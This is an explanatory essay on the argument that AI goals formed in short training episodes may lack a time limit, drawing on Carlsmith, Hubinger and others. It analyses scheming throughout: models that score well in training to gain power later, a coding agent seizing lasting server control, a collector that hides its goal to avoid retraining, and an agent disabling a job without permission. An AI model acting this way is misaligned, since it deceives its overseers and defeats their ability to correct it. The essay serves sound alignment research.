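# The simplicity argument that trained AI goals lack a time limit

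## Training episodes and the time span of a goal

The simplicity argument about time limits is an AI safety argument about the goals that AI systems acquire in training. Developers score a system in training only on what happens within a limited period, or episode, such as one chess game or one programming job. Some researchers nonetheless expect the resulting goal to have no end date, because "the code works" is a simpler goal than "the code works until the episode ends". If they are right, short and ordinary training tasks could produce systems that pursue outcomes far in the future, without anyone intending to build such systems. Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose *Scheming AIs* (2023) examined whether advanced AI systems might behave well in training only in order to gain power afterwards.

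### How training scores and changes a model

Current AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model takes a series of actions, and a scoring process assigns the result a number called the reward. Gradient descent then uses the reward to estimate how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the expected reward, and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that raises it. Training repeats this many thousands of times, and actions that led to high reward become more likely. The model's reasons for acting affect the reward only through the actions they lead to.

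Most reinforcement learning algorithms aim to raise a sum of rewards over time, the return. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write it in two ways. Without an end point it is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after that, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite. With a fixed end at time T, the same sum stops at the reward for step T.

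Behaviour can depend a good deal on where the sum stops. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot to travel forwards. When its algorithm used the stopped sum and its input included the time remaining, the robot learned to throw itself forward and fall over just as time ran out. In another version, the algorithm added an estimate, at each cut-off, of the rewards that would have followed. Training episodes of only 200 steps then produced a robot that could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. In both cases the researchers chose the horizon and built it into the algorithm, whereas the simplicity argument concerns a goal inside the model, whose horizon nobody has chosen.

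### What counts as an episode

Textbooks define an episode as the sequence of events from a starting state to a terminal state. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that one episode does not affect how the environment behaves in the next. Carlsmith points out that such definitions leave open how to choose the start and end, and he distinguishes two meanings of "episode" that people tend to conflate.

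The word "episode" can be used in two senses. An intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers have decided to call an episode, often because they give a reward at the end of it. Examples are a game of chess and a user's conversation with a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the period over which the consequences of an action can causally influence the updates that gradient descent makes. If a training run lasts from 1 January to 1 July, no update can depend on anything that happens after 1 July, so the incentivized episode is at most six months long and may be far shorter. Carlsmith uses "episode" on its own to mean the incentivized episode, and the argument about time limits depends on that sense.

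His example is a model that learns to collect gold coins. In training, it has ten minutes and is rewarded for the coins it holds at the end, so the updates depend only on those ten minutes. The model might learn the goal "maximize gold coins in the next ten minutes" or "maximize gold coins over all time", and the two could earn the same reward. Training does not penalise a model for ignoring later minutes, and it penalises a model for giving them weight only if the model then collects fewer coins in the first ten.

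The period that developers call an episode may not end at the causal boundary. Carlsmith illustrates this with a game in which an agent can, each day, either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. Suppose the developers call each day an episode. In experiments that David Krueger and colleagues published in 2020, simple agents using policy gradients, a standard family of algorithms, learned to take the reward for themselves. Some agents using Q-learning, which stores a running estimate of the value of each action, learned to give almost 90 per cent of the time, even though their algorithm formally ignored rewards on later days, so the end of the day was not the causal boundary for them. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) applies a similar test, counting a boundary as substantive only if the learner depends on the signal that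 marks it or if a reset there has a real effect, such as wiping out earlier consequences.

A newer definition, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, is based on actions instead of time, with an episode being the set of actions that share a reward with the current one. A single transcript can then contain two episodes, as when a model does a job and then earns a separate reward for admitting its mistakes. When the model receives one reward at the end of a session, which Redwood Research describes as standard practice for language models, an episode is roughly the same under both definitions.

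A supervisor might reward an action today because she predicts that it will raise profits next year. Carlsmith does not count next year as part of the episode, because the update responds to her prediction and not to the profits. Developers can therefore use short episodes to train a model towards long-term results. A code reviewer who marks down a fix that looks hard to maintain already does this in a small way. The dispute over simplicity is about the case where training puts no such pressure on the model to pursue long-term results.

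### A coding agent and three goals it might learn

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by reading files, editing them and running commands. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of how one was trained. The agent receives a copy of the project and a description of a bug or a requested feature. Its session ends when it submits its changes (a "patch") or reaches a limit of 150 turns or 5,400 seconds. A set of tests then runs on the patched code, including some that failed before the patch and some that already passed. The reward is 1 if every test passes, 0.5 if every test passes but the agent ran out of time or turns before submitting, and 0 if any test fails.

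In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the all-or-nothing reward the standard recipe for such agents. They write it as a product, R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ, where each o is 1 if a test passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the reward zero. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a related system that runs the tests on a fresh copy of the project with only the agent's patch applied. The agent cannot see or influence this copy.

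*SWE-World* (2026) uses "episode" for a session that ends with the submission. The causal episode runs slightly longer, because the test results also feed into the update. Let T be the moment when those results are in. After T, customers may install the code, or it may break in a year's time, but neither event can affect the model's parameters. T is a moment in clock time, though the agent may measure time differently. Song and colleagues describe a set-up in which a message after each turn gives the number of steps remaining. Carlsmith calls clock time "calendar time" and time measured in steps, clicks or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) "model time".

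Assume, as Carlsmith does, that the trained agent is goal-directed: it makes and carries out plans towards some objective, using what it has learned about the world. What might the objective be? Write sₜ for the state of the world at time t, counting from the start of the session, and let w(sₜ) be 1 if the code works at that time and 0 if it does not. Write c for the code that the agent submits. Three candidates are:

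- **An unlimited goal**, "the code works", in the sense of now and from now on: U∞ = w(s₀) + w(s₁) + w(s₂) + …, with no last term.
- **A time-limited goal**, "the code works until the episode ends": U_T = w(s₀) + w(s₁) + … + w(s_T), and nothing after that.
- **An output-bound goal**, "submit correct code": U_out = q(c), where q measures a property of the submission itself.

The unlimited sum can grow without bound. A discount factor would prevent this, and the goal would still count as unlimited because every future moment would carry some weight. The output-bound goal follows Carlsmith's example of a model that values the honesty of its answer and gives no weight to the answer's effects. Such a goal contains no reference to time, but it still does not extend past the episode.

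In training, all three goals can lead to the same behaviour. The unlimited sum is the time-limited sum plus a tail:

U∞ = U_T + [w(s_T₊₁) + w(s_T₊₂) + …]

The two goals lead to different actions only if the agent can improve the tail by accepting a lower U_T, or if its options are equally good up to T but differ afterwards. An ordinary training session gives little opportunity for the first, because a sound repair that works at T will normally keep working, and the agent can affect the later world only through its patch. So an agent with any of the three goals would find the bug, fix it, submit the fix and receive a reward of 1. The second case arises if one possible repair will last and another will fail next month. An agent with the unlimited goal would prefer the lasting repair and one with the time-limited goal would be indifferent, but if both repairs pass today's tests, they receive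 the same reward.

The three coding goals agree only over the situations that training happens to contain, which is a weaker kind of agreement than having the same meaning. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, distinguish the form in which an agent represents a goal from the goal's meaning, which they suggest treating as a ranking of possible ways of behaving. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" differ in form but rank most behaviour in about the same way.

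The goals can favor different actions. Suppose a company later puts the agent on an eight-hour shift looking after a live service, with the end of the shift replacing T. In the second hour, the agent installs a correct fix, then discovers that an automatic job will overwrite it with the old, faulty version. The agent could disable the job with a little effort, but it doesn't have permission. Judged only by each goal, the best action depends on when the job will run.

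| Goal | In training | Job runs in hour five | Job runs next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Submit a working fix | Disable the job | Disable the job |
| Time-limited | Submit a working fix | Disable the job | Leave it alone |
| Output-bound | Submit a working fix | Leave it alone | Leave it alone |

If the job runs in hour five, the service is broken for the last three hours of the shift, which lowers both U_T and U∞. If it runs next week, it lowers only U∞. The output-bound score does not change in either case, since the agent has already submitted its code and q(c) is fixed.

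### Why the time span matters

The worry behind this discussion is scheming, which Carlsmith defines as performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, either for the model itself or for other AI systems. He names three requirements. First, the model needs situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is a model in training, what the training rewards and broadly how the world works. Second, it needs a beyond-episode goal, one that gives weight to consequences after the episode ends. Third, it must conclude that scoring well now will bring the power to advance that goal.

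Situational awareness may not be much of an obstacle. Carlsmith expected it by default in many advanced systems, though he thought coding might not need it. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski et al., 2026) describes it as common and as growing with capability. That makes the goal more important. Suppose the coding agent has the unlimited goal and understands that its developers will retrain it if it performs badly. It may then have a reason to pass every test now and to secure lasting control over the servers once it is in use. The time-limited goal gives it no reason to follow this plan, because power gained after T adds nothing to U_T. The output-bound goal gives it no reason to do so either.

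A goal with a limited horizon could also motivate scheming. When the episode lasts ninety minutes, a goal with a horizon of one year extends far beyond it. Even a model with an unlimited goal might not scheme, because it might see no good prospect of gaining power or might judge that waiting is a poor strategy. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same distinction among models that pursue reward for its own sake. A model that seeks reward only in the current episode loses nothing if its developers withdraw it afterwards, so it has little reason to hide its goal. A model that seeks reward across later episodes does have a reason, and the post calls such models "essentially schemers". Carlsmith notes that models whose goals stop at T can also deceive people or seek power within the episode, especially if it is long.

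When several goals earn the same reward, which one the model ends up with depends on inductive bias, the researchers' term for whatever makes training settle on one of several solutions that score equally well. One possible inductive bias is a preference for simple solutions, and Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of measuring simplicity. The first is code-length simplicity, which he calls "re-writing simplicity" and takes from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. By this measure, what a network does is simpler if a shorter program, in a language such as Python, can do the same thing. The second is parameter simplicity, by which what a network does is simpler if it uses fewer of its parameters to do it.

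## The case that an unlimited goal is simpler to learn

A preference for simple solutions counts against time limits only if a time limit makes a goal more complicated. Researchers who expect unlimited goals think it does. In their view, "the code works" describes a condition of the world but not when that condition stops mattering, so a time limit would have to be added.

### Why a goal might have no time limit by default

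Carlsmith argues that one basic reason to expect beyond-episode goals is that goals do not come with time limits by default, and are even less likely to come with one that falls exactly at the end of the episode. Making a model indifferent to everything after a certain point takes extra work. Developers may not know how to do this, or may not want to if they are hoping for a system that pursues long-term projects.

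Carlsmith's example is a model that developers train on maths problems. "Solve the math problem I've been given" seems a natural goal for it to learn. If the model gets five minutes for each problem, that limits how long it can work, but it may still care afterwards whether the problem gets solved. If it runs out of time and could do something now to get the problem solved next week, its goal would give it a reason to do so. Carlsmith notes that the model might still not seek power for that purpose, because doing so has downsides. Whether it does may also depend on whether it wants the problem solved, which anyone could do at any time, or wants to solve it itself, which it can do only while it is still running.

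Carlsmith compares the model with humans who discount the future only to the extent that it is uncertain or beyond their influence. Such people give little thought to the distant future, but they do not think it matters less. The coding agent could work the same way. Under the unlimited goal, the expected value of an action a is

E[U∞ | a] = P(code works at time 0 | a) + P(code works at time 1 | a) + …

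If the agent cannot tell which of two repairs is more likely to be working next year, next year's terms are equal and cancel out. The agent then chooses as if it had a short horizon, although its goal has no time limit. Its horizon would appear to lengthen as it became better at predicting or controlling later events. The comparison with humans shows that concern without a time limit is possible, but it is weaker evidence that such concern is normal, since many people also care less about later outcomes simply because they are later.

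Carlsmith weighs this default against the fact that training never directly rewards concern for what happens after the episode, and penalises such concern when it reduces reward. But he is also unsure how a model would measure time, which makes him somewhat more inclined to expect goals that extend past the episode.

### The stamp collector

Berglund (2023) appeals explicitly to simplicity in *Non-myopia stories*, a post that collects six ways a model could become "non-myopic", meaning that it cares about more than the current episode. The running example is an AI that collects stamps and is rewarded at the end of each day for that day's stamps. Berglund argues that "maximize stamps indefinitely" is a simpler goal than "maximize stamps up until 11:59 pm today" because it does not need to specify a duration.

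A time limit makes a goal more complicated. A goal with a fixed end date would fit the first day of training but give the model no reason to collect anything on the second. To fit every day, the goal needs a rule for working out which day it is and ignoring whatever happens after that day ends. The goal "the code works" needs no such rule. Adding a time limit to it would require a more awkward one, because the coding agent's sessions end at different moments, depending on when it submits, and the causal episode continues until the test results are in.

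Berglund supports the idea with the example of a model that learns to obey users. The model could acquire one goal for requests to write a poem and another for questions, or it could acquire the single goal "be obedient", which is simpler and generalises better to new tasks. This example gives limited support to the claim about time, because "be obedient" replaces a long list of rules and can help the model earn extra reward whenever training includes a kind of request that the list does not cover. Removing a deadline shortens the goal by one clause and might not help the model with any training task.

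In the comments on the post, one reader ranked simplicity as the most likely of the six routes. Another explained that many people in machine learning expect the reverse because the model receives no reward for what happens after an episode, and so seems to have no reason to care about it. Both sides agree that ordinary training may not push the model either way, but they draw opposite conclusions because they imagine goals differently. If a model comes to care about particular outcomes only as reward attaches to them, its concern should stop roughly where the reward stops. The simplicity argument requires something more like a model that learns a description of a desirable state of the world, so that its concern extends to every time at which the description applies.

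### The argument in numbered steps

With the coding pair as the example, the argument runs as follows.

1. A time limit is an addition to the content of a goal. "The code works until the episode ends" contains everything in "the code works", plus a stopping rule.
2. The two goals earn the same reward in training.
3. When two goals earn the same reward, training tends to settle on the simpler one.
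4. So training tends to produce the goal without the time limit.

Carlsmith's default argument rests mostly on premise 1, and Berglund's version adds premise 3. The conclusion is a tendency, and its strength depends on how much complexity the stopping rule adds and how strongly training favours simplicity. The argument also compares only these two goals. The output-bound goal, "submit correct code", has no stopping rule either, so the argument gives no reason to expect "the code works" instead.

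Premise 2 is easiest to defend early in training. Before Carlsmith's coin collector has situational awareness, the two goals may serve it equally well, because it does not know that other episodes exist or because it seldom has a chance to give up coins now for more coins later. But if the model does not know that anything follows the episode, it may be unclear which of the two goals it has, and this might be settled only when it learns that there is a future to care about.

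Premise 1 is less obvious when the goals are written as formulas instead of English sentences. U∞ drops the T from U_T, but the discount factor that would keep the unlimited sum finite adds a number to the goal. A defender of the premise could answer that a network need not represent its goal as a sum, and that a rough preference for working code is enough to guide its actions.

Critics have three main replies. Some think models learn the limit from the training data. They deny premise 2, because some episodes will penalise a model for looking too far ahead, so the scores are not equal. Others think context supplies the limit. They deny premise 1, because a model can stop pursuing its goal when a task is over even if the goal contains no deadline. A third group accepts that a limit adds something, but holds that a capable model can represent it with almost no added complexity. This would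 weaken premise 3, since a preference for simplicity may have no noticeable effect when the difference is tiny. Premise 3 also depends on what "simpler" means inside a neural network, where a goal is not an English sentence.

### Dropping the limit on reflection

All four steps assume that training gives the model a definite goal. One reader of *Non-myopia stories* doubted this and expected training to give the stamp collector a set of behaviours like those that had brought in stamps before, with no overall aim of maximising stamps. Such a model might still acquire an unlimited goal later by thinking about what it wants.

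Carlsmith describes one way a model could come to have a goal with no time limit. At first the model has a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and half-formed desires, which works well enough for much of training. Later it starts to examine them and put them in order. A model with various habits that favour collecting gold coins might conclude that what it "really wants" is as many gold coins as possible over all time. In this story, the long-term goal does not develop from a well-defined short-term one. Carlsmith reads Nate Soares and Holden Karnofsky, two writers on AI risk, as assuming that models will go through some such step.

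The coding agent might start with a habit of running the tests before it submits, an aversion to error messages and a reluctance to leave a known bug in place. None of these has a time limit. If the agent looked for a single aim behind them, "I want the code to work" would be an obvious choice. "I want the code to work until the test results are in" would fit its past behaviour equally well, but the cut-off might seem arbitrary because it has nothing to do with why working code is worth having. The agent could then drop the cut-off, much as a person who cares about her own town's river might start to care about the next town's river once she notices she has no reason to care less about it.

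In this route, simplicity is a standard that the model applies in its own reasoning, whereas in the main argument it is a bias in how gradient descent selects among networks. The route could therefore succeed even if premise 3 is false. Carlsmith sees a loose connection between the two, since people who arrive at very long-term goals through moral philosophy sometimes defend their views as simpler.

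Carlsmith doubts that these people tell us much about what AI systems will do. Some humans do other demanding intellectual work with little interest in this kind of systematic reflection, and it is unclear whether harder work would require it. Reflection also doesn't have to lead to long-term goals, especially if the original habits were mostly aimed at things within the episode. Reflective people often choose to concentrate on the short term. Carlsmith also worries that the people making the prediction may be biased. Many AI alignment researchers are longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, and they may too readily assume that any rational mind would come to share that outlook.

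The coding agent's habits support his point about where reflection leads. They all concern what it does during a session, and "do sound work and hand it over" summarizes them at least as well as "make the code work forever". The reflection route therefore works only if there is a further reason for the model to choose the second summary.

### How the counting argument differs

People often conflate the simplicity argument with the counting argument for scheming. According to the counting argument, many different long-term goals could lead a model to scheme, and so to score well in training. A model that scores well without scheming needs a more specific goal, one that fits what training rewards. Among the possible models that score well, schemers should therefore outnumber non-schemers, making training more likely to produce a schemer.

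In *Summing up "Scheming AIs"*, Carlsmith judges that a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of the counting argument. He thinks this argument also underlies the story in which beyond-episode goals arise naturally, since a wide variety of the goals that training might produce would extend beyond the episode.

The counting and simplicity arguments nonetheless support different conclusions about time. Imagine five versions of the coding agent's goal that all earn the same reward. One ends with the episode, three end a day, a year and a century later, and one never ends. Four of the five extend beyond the episode, so counting favours a beyond-episode goal, but it doesn't favour the unlimited goal over the other three. The simplicity argument does favour the unlimited goal, because each of the other four needs a stopping rule, and "stop after a year" is no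 simpler than "stop when the episode ends". If training has no bias towards simplicity, the simplicity argument fails, but the counting argument may survive. The number of goals in each group may hardly matter, however, if training strongly favours some goals over others.

One source of the confusion is that counting can serve as a rough measure of simplicity. Hubinger (2022) uses it this way in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, asking how many details of a model have to be fixed to get a model of a given kind. Fixing k yes-or-no details leaves one in 2ᵏ of the possible models, so a kind that requires fewer fixed details includes more models.

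Hubinger's illustration, which he credits to Buck Shlegeris, is a God who wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it tells him. Blaise Pascal, who stands for the scheming model, follows it only to stay out of hell. There is essentially one way to be a Christ and there are several ways to be a Luther, but a Pascal can want anything, provided that he wants it over the long term. Hubinger argues that a Christ-like model's goal has to contain everything its developers want, whereas a Pascal-like model's goal could be as simple as gold coins or paperclips.

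Hubinger compares goals with different content. "Gold coins over the long term" is simple mainly because it leaves out the complicated things the developers wanted. The two coding goals differ only in whether they have a time limit, so the difference in complexity is presumably much smaller. Someone could accept Hubinger's comparison and still doubt that the time limit makes any difference.

### Whether training would lengthen a goal to raise reward

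In the same talk, Hubinger describes how gradient descent itself might turn a short-term goal into a long-term one. The model starts with a proxy, a rough goal that usually leads to reward but does not match it exactly. It then learns how its training works. He argues that gradient descent can then raise the reward by making the proxy long-term. For example, a model whose goal is to get gold coins for ever would have a reason to scheme, and so to do exactly what the training rewards.

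Berglund retells the story with a collector that wants only blue stamps. With a one-day horizon, it passes up good opportunities to collect other colours and loses reward. If it wanted blue stamps indefinitely, it might collect every colour during training to keep gradient descent from changing its goal, then collect only blue stamps later. This longer-term goal would raise its reward straight away.

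Hubinger argues that gradient descent wouldn't correct the colour preference instead, because specifying what the developers want can take a long series of corrections. He compares a model that learns to look up their wishes to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, a rule that fails when that thing is not its mother. Making the existing goal long-term is, by contrast, "a really short and simple modification", because the model can already plan and will work out for itself that it should play along with what the developers want.

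Hubinger uses "simple" to describe how small a change would turn one network into another, whereas in the simplicity argument it describes how complicated the resulting goal is. The simplicity argument also has the unlimited and time-limited goals earning equal reward, with simplicity breaking the tie, while in Hubinger's story the long-term goal wins because it earns more reward.

Carlsmith distinguishes beyond-episode goals that arise independently of scheming from those that arise because they lead to scheming. If training produces a long-term goal because scheming is rewarded, it should produce whatever goal makes the model scheme, even one that takes a lot of resources to achieve. The simplicity argument gives no reason to expect training to select goals because they lead to scheming.

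Hubinger's mechanism also requires that the model's current goal earn less than the full reward. He accepts that a model whose proxies already match the training objective would gain nothing by becoming deceptive. In the coding pair, the agent that wants its code to work until the episode ends already receives the full reward if its code passes every test. Extending its goal past the episode could not raise that reward, so only the simplicity argument could explain why it would end up with the unlimited version.

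Carlsmith's main objection to the mechanism is that gradient descent's steps may be too small. Turning a non-schemer into a schemer seems to require a continuous path between the two, with each tiny change in the parameters improving the reward. Suppose a model that helps with science wants to satisfy its curiosity during the current episode, and training extends its horizon slightly. If it cannot escape retraining within that longer period, it still has no reason to scheme. Removing the time limit altogether might give it a reason, but it is unclear whether a tiny change in the parameters could remove the limit.

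Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, makes a similar argument about pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. A model that understood its situation would expect much more training, followed by close oversight during much of the next stage. Scheming would be worthwhile only if its goal extended beyond all of that. A slightly longer time horizon would bring no such benefit and would reduce the model's reward, so Wheaton expects gradient descent not to lengthen it.

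Carlsmith asks the reader to imagine a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It seems that a small enough adjustment to the strength of the connections in his brain would not make him a longtermist. Part of the reason may be that his goals are not stored separately from the rest of his thinking. Some accounts of scheming treat a model as a planning engine with a slot for a goal, so that swapping in a new goal immediately redirects the whole engine. Carlsmith doubts that humans are built this way. If models are not, gradient descent would have to change more than the goal.

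He does not think the objection rules the mechanism out. Networks have an enormous number of parameters, and intuitions about what small improvements can achieve in them are unreliable, just as people once found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve. He also describes an intermediate case, in which a model has many drives and one of them, perhaps a long-term curiosity, starts to produce a little scheming. Gradient descent could then gradually strengthen that part of the model, with each step raising the reward. But the long-term drive has to exist first, and a bias towards goals without time limits is one possible explanation for it.

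In a comment on Hubinger's talk, Robert Kirk questions whether making goals long-term is as easy as Hubinger suggests. The model would need a conception of the long term and the ability to plan that far ahead, and it may lack both while its goals are forming. Kirk also doubts that extending a goal's time horizon is any easier than correcting the goal, because a model must already represent what training rewards in order to scheme well, and gradient descent could make that representation its goal.

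Kirk adds, more tentatively, that some proxies may depend on time. If training tasks are of similar length, a model might learn to wrap up its work and prepare to present it, which is useful only near the end of an episode. It is hard to say what a long-term version of that goal would be. Training encourages the coding agent to learn something similar, since it loses reward if it does not submit in time.

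## The reply that training data teach the time limit

Premise 2 of the simplicity argument is that the unlimited and the time-limited goal earn the same reward in training. Critics of the premise expect a model with the unlimited goal to sometimes give up reward to improve things later. Each time, training would push it away from that goal. With enough such episodes, the model would learn the time limit from the data, however simple the unlimited goal is.

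### What gradient descent rewards and penalises

Carlsmith considers this penalty, together with the lack of any direct reward for looking past the episode, the most salient reason to doubt that beyond-episode goals will arise naturally. He returns to his example of a model that has five minutes for a maths problem. It might calculate that the problem is more likely to get solved eventually if it spends the five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve it in the next century. The letter may serve the model's goal, but it earns no reward, so gradient descent makes such letters less likely.

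The coding agent could face a similar choice. Suppose it has twenty turns left and one test still fails. It can finish the repair or use the turns to build a tool that would catch and fix faults in the code for years. If the tool is good enough, building it scores higher under U∞. Finishing the repair scores higher under U_T and under the all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 for the repair and 0 for the tool. A conflict episode is one in which the two goals rank different actions highest.

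A small model of the choice makes the asymmetry clearer. Let the agent pick whichever action maximises

U_T + λV

where V is the value of everything after the episode and λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight that the agent gives it. The time-limited goal has λ = 0 and the unlimited goal has λ = 1. Assume that the reward equals U_T and that the agent plans perfectly. An agent with λ = 0 then already picks the action with the highest reward, so a larger λ can only lower the reward or leave it the same.

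However, the downward pressure stops before λ reaches zero. Suppose the coin collector can take either ten coins during the episode, or six during the episode and eight afterwards. It prefers the second option when 6 + 8λ is more than 10, so when λ is above 0.5. Once training has lowered λ to about 0.5, the agent takes the ten coins and training has nothing left to correct. If the second option offers 400 later coins instead of eight, the threshold falls to 0.01. Larger offers of later coins therefore let training remove weaker concern for the future, but some concern could survive any finite set of offers, and it might still affect what the model does if it ever could influence the future on a large scale.

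### Offering coins now against coins later

Carlsmith proposes that developers create such episodes on purpose, as part of a general method he calls "mundane adversarial training". Developers show the model many situations, limited to those they can actually set up, in which the goal they want leads to different actions from other goals that have scored equally well. For example, a model that likes gold things in general will score as well as one that likes gold coins, until it meets a gold cupcake that is easier to reach than a coin. To test whether a coin-seeking model cares about the future, developers would offer it more coins later in return for coins now, then train it not to accept. Even without such offers, Carlsmith expects beyond-episode goals to risk losing some reward, because a model that works towards later consequences spends effort on things that do not affect the gradients.

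The delay before the extra coins arrive affects which goals training on the offer can remove. Four collectors might differ in how long they care about coins: until the episode ends, for a day after it, for a year after it, or forever. If the extra coins arrive in two years, only the last collector has a reason to accept. If they arrive an hour after the episode, all but the first do. Short delays therefore discourage all three goals that extend beyond the episode, whereas a long delay could remove the unlimited goal and leave the one-year goal in place.

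Pardo and colleagues describe a task, the Last Moment problem, in which every episode contains a conflict of this kind. The agent starts in state A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and it receives a reward of -1 at every later step. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, so the best policy is to wait and jump on the last one, for a score of 1. An agent that counted penalties after the cut-off would never jump, and would score 0.

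An agent that can observe the remaining time can learn to jump at the last moment, but the best policy for an agent that cannot is to stay in state A whenever the episode is longer than one step. The second agent then behaves exactly like an agent with an unlimited goal, even though training rewards the opposite in every episode. So conflict episodes can teach a time limit only to a model that can detect when the limit falls.

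The coin trade is close to the game in which an agent can give up reward to benefit its successor. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, used a version in which cooperating lowers the current reward by half a unit and adds one unit at the next step. Their ordinary policy-gradient learners defected, as the gradient argument predicts.

The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards and the basic learning rule were the same. The selection step could favour learners that had benefited from their own earlier sacrifices. When the researchers rotated learners among copies of the environment,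 so that each sacrifice benefited a different learner, cooperation mostly fell towards its original level.

A single adjustable number set each agent's probability of defecting, so these agents were too simple to have goals. The experiment therefore supports the gradient argument as a claim about behaviour, and it shows that the claim depends on the whole training process. Carlsmith notes that researchers who try many algorithms and keep the best one add another selection step, though he thinks such steps are generally too weak compared with gradient descent to matter much here.

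### How many conflict episodes it would take

A rough calculation shows how a preference for simplicity might trade off against the evidence from conflict episodes. It idealises training as Bayesian updating, in which each goal starts with a probability that each episode revises. Real training may not work this way.

Suppose the time limit adds k bits to the description of the goal, and each extra bit halves a goal's starting probability. The unlimited goal then starts ahead by 2ᵏ to 1. Let each conflict episode divide those odds by a factor b. All other episodes leave the odds unchanged, because both goals lead to the same rewarded action. After n conflict episodes, the odds in favour of the unlimited goal are

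2ᵏ / bⁿ

and the two goals are level when n = k / log₂ b.

With k = 10 and b = 2, the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favor of the unlimited goal. Ten conflict episodes make the odds even, and ten more make them 1,024 to 1 in favor of the time-limited goal. Without conflict episodes, the odds don't change, even if the agent fixes a million ordinary bugs.

The number of conflict episodes needed grows in proportion to k, so even a limit that took 100 bits to specify would need only 100 of them at b = 2. If one training episode in 10,000 were a conflict episode, ten would turn up in about 100,000 episodes. On these assumptions, the critics' reply works even if conflict episodes are rare, as long as training includes some. Whether ordinary training contains any is an empirical question.

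The factor b depends on how strictly training responds to lost reward. Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how much training tolerates behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. He compares a low-slack process to a finance firm that immediately fires anyone whose profits fall behind, and a high-slack process to a firm whose employees can drink martinis at lunch provided they make some money sometimes. More slack brings b closer to 1. At b = 1.1, cancelling a ten-bit lead takes 73 conflict episodes, and at b = 1.01 it takes 697.

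Carlsmith does not know how much slack to expect. He guesses that pre-training leaves less of it than reinforcement learning does, and that developers could reduce it by training for longer and on more data. But he distinguishes slack from the variety of training situations. If the only gold things in training are coins, even the strictest process cannot separate a liking for coins from a liking for gold. Similarly, greater strictness raises b but does not change the odds between the two coding goals if n is zero.

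### Models that decline the trade

The calculation also assumes that a model with the unlimited goal will act on it during a conflict episode, but a model with situational awareness may not. A collector that wants coins over all time and understands how training works can foresee that accepting the later coins will lead gradient descent to change its goal. If it expects to collect a million coins after training with its goal unchanged, it would be foolish to risk them to gain eight. So it takes the ten coins now, just as a collector with the time-limited goal would. The offer no longer distinguishes the two goals, and b is 1.

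For this reason, Carlsmith is more hopeful about training against beyond-episode goals that arise before situational awareness than against those that arise after it. But he points out that a model may understand its situation for some time without using that knowledge to protect its goals, and the offer could still work during that period.

Even before then, the offer works only if the model knows some things and not others. The collector must know that there is a time after the episode and believe that the later coins will arrive, or it has nothing to trade for. It must not yet realise that its answer will affect its goals. A game-playing agent trained from scratch might never learn that later episodes exist. A language model might already know too much, because before reinforcement learning begins it reads a great deal about the world, including how developers train AI systems.

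Carlsmith is less sure that this reading teaches a model much about its own situation. Wheaton argues more confidently that it does not, because most internet text contains no clues about the model's circumstances and knowing those circumstances would not help it predict the next word. If Wheaton is right, developers would have some time at the start of later training to offer trades that the model takes at face value. Carlsmith suggests that developers learn to detect and control when situational awareness arises, so that they would know how long they had.

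### Predictions from the length of training

Some critics think training episodes are short enough to make short-term goals the default. One is Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of highly capable AI at Google DeepMind. In an interview recorded on 4 December 2025 and published by 80,000 Hours in June 2026, he accepted that developers might accidentally train models to deceive. But he expected reinforcement learning episodes to last a week or a month at most, not a year. He therefore argued that the default prediction is a model that looks for ways to get a high score over that span. He thought a motive for taking over the world would need a considerably longer horizon.

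Shah's prediction is most convincing for a model that wants a high score. When the grader issues the score at the end of the week, the model has either got what it wanted or failed, unless it also wants future scores. Wanting the code to work sets no such deadline. If working code brings a high score in every training episode, a week of training is consistent with wanting the score, wanting code that works until the end of the week, or wanting code that works with no time limit. Shah allows that behaviour from short tasks might generalise to long ones. He calls this plausible because he knows of no argument that rules it out, but he does not expect it by default.

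Experiments with deadlines confirm that models can learn about time when their reward depends on it. In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave simple agents a choice of five ways to think about a task, with the more accurate ways taking longer. An agent trained in a version where thinking took no time was then given deadlines. It chose the slowest method in 93.6 per cent of episodes and missed the deadline in 79 per cent. An agent trained with the deadlines chose the slowest method 21.2 per cent of the time and never missed a deadline.

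*Timely Machine* (2026) reports a similar contrast for language models. When the researchers cut time budgets by a quarter, the small model Qwen3-8B could not adapt and often failed to finish. Another model of the same size, which they had trained to work within time budgets, checked how much time remained and shortened its reasoning to fit.

These results concern how long a model works, but the dispute is about how long it cares about the outcome. An agent that wants its code to work forever also has to submit before the deadline, or nobody will install the patch. Learning to finish on time therefore raises the reward for both coding goals and does not change the odds between them.

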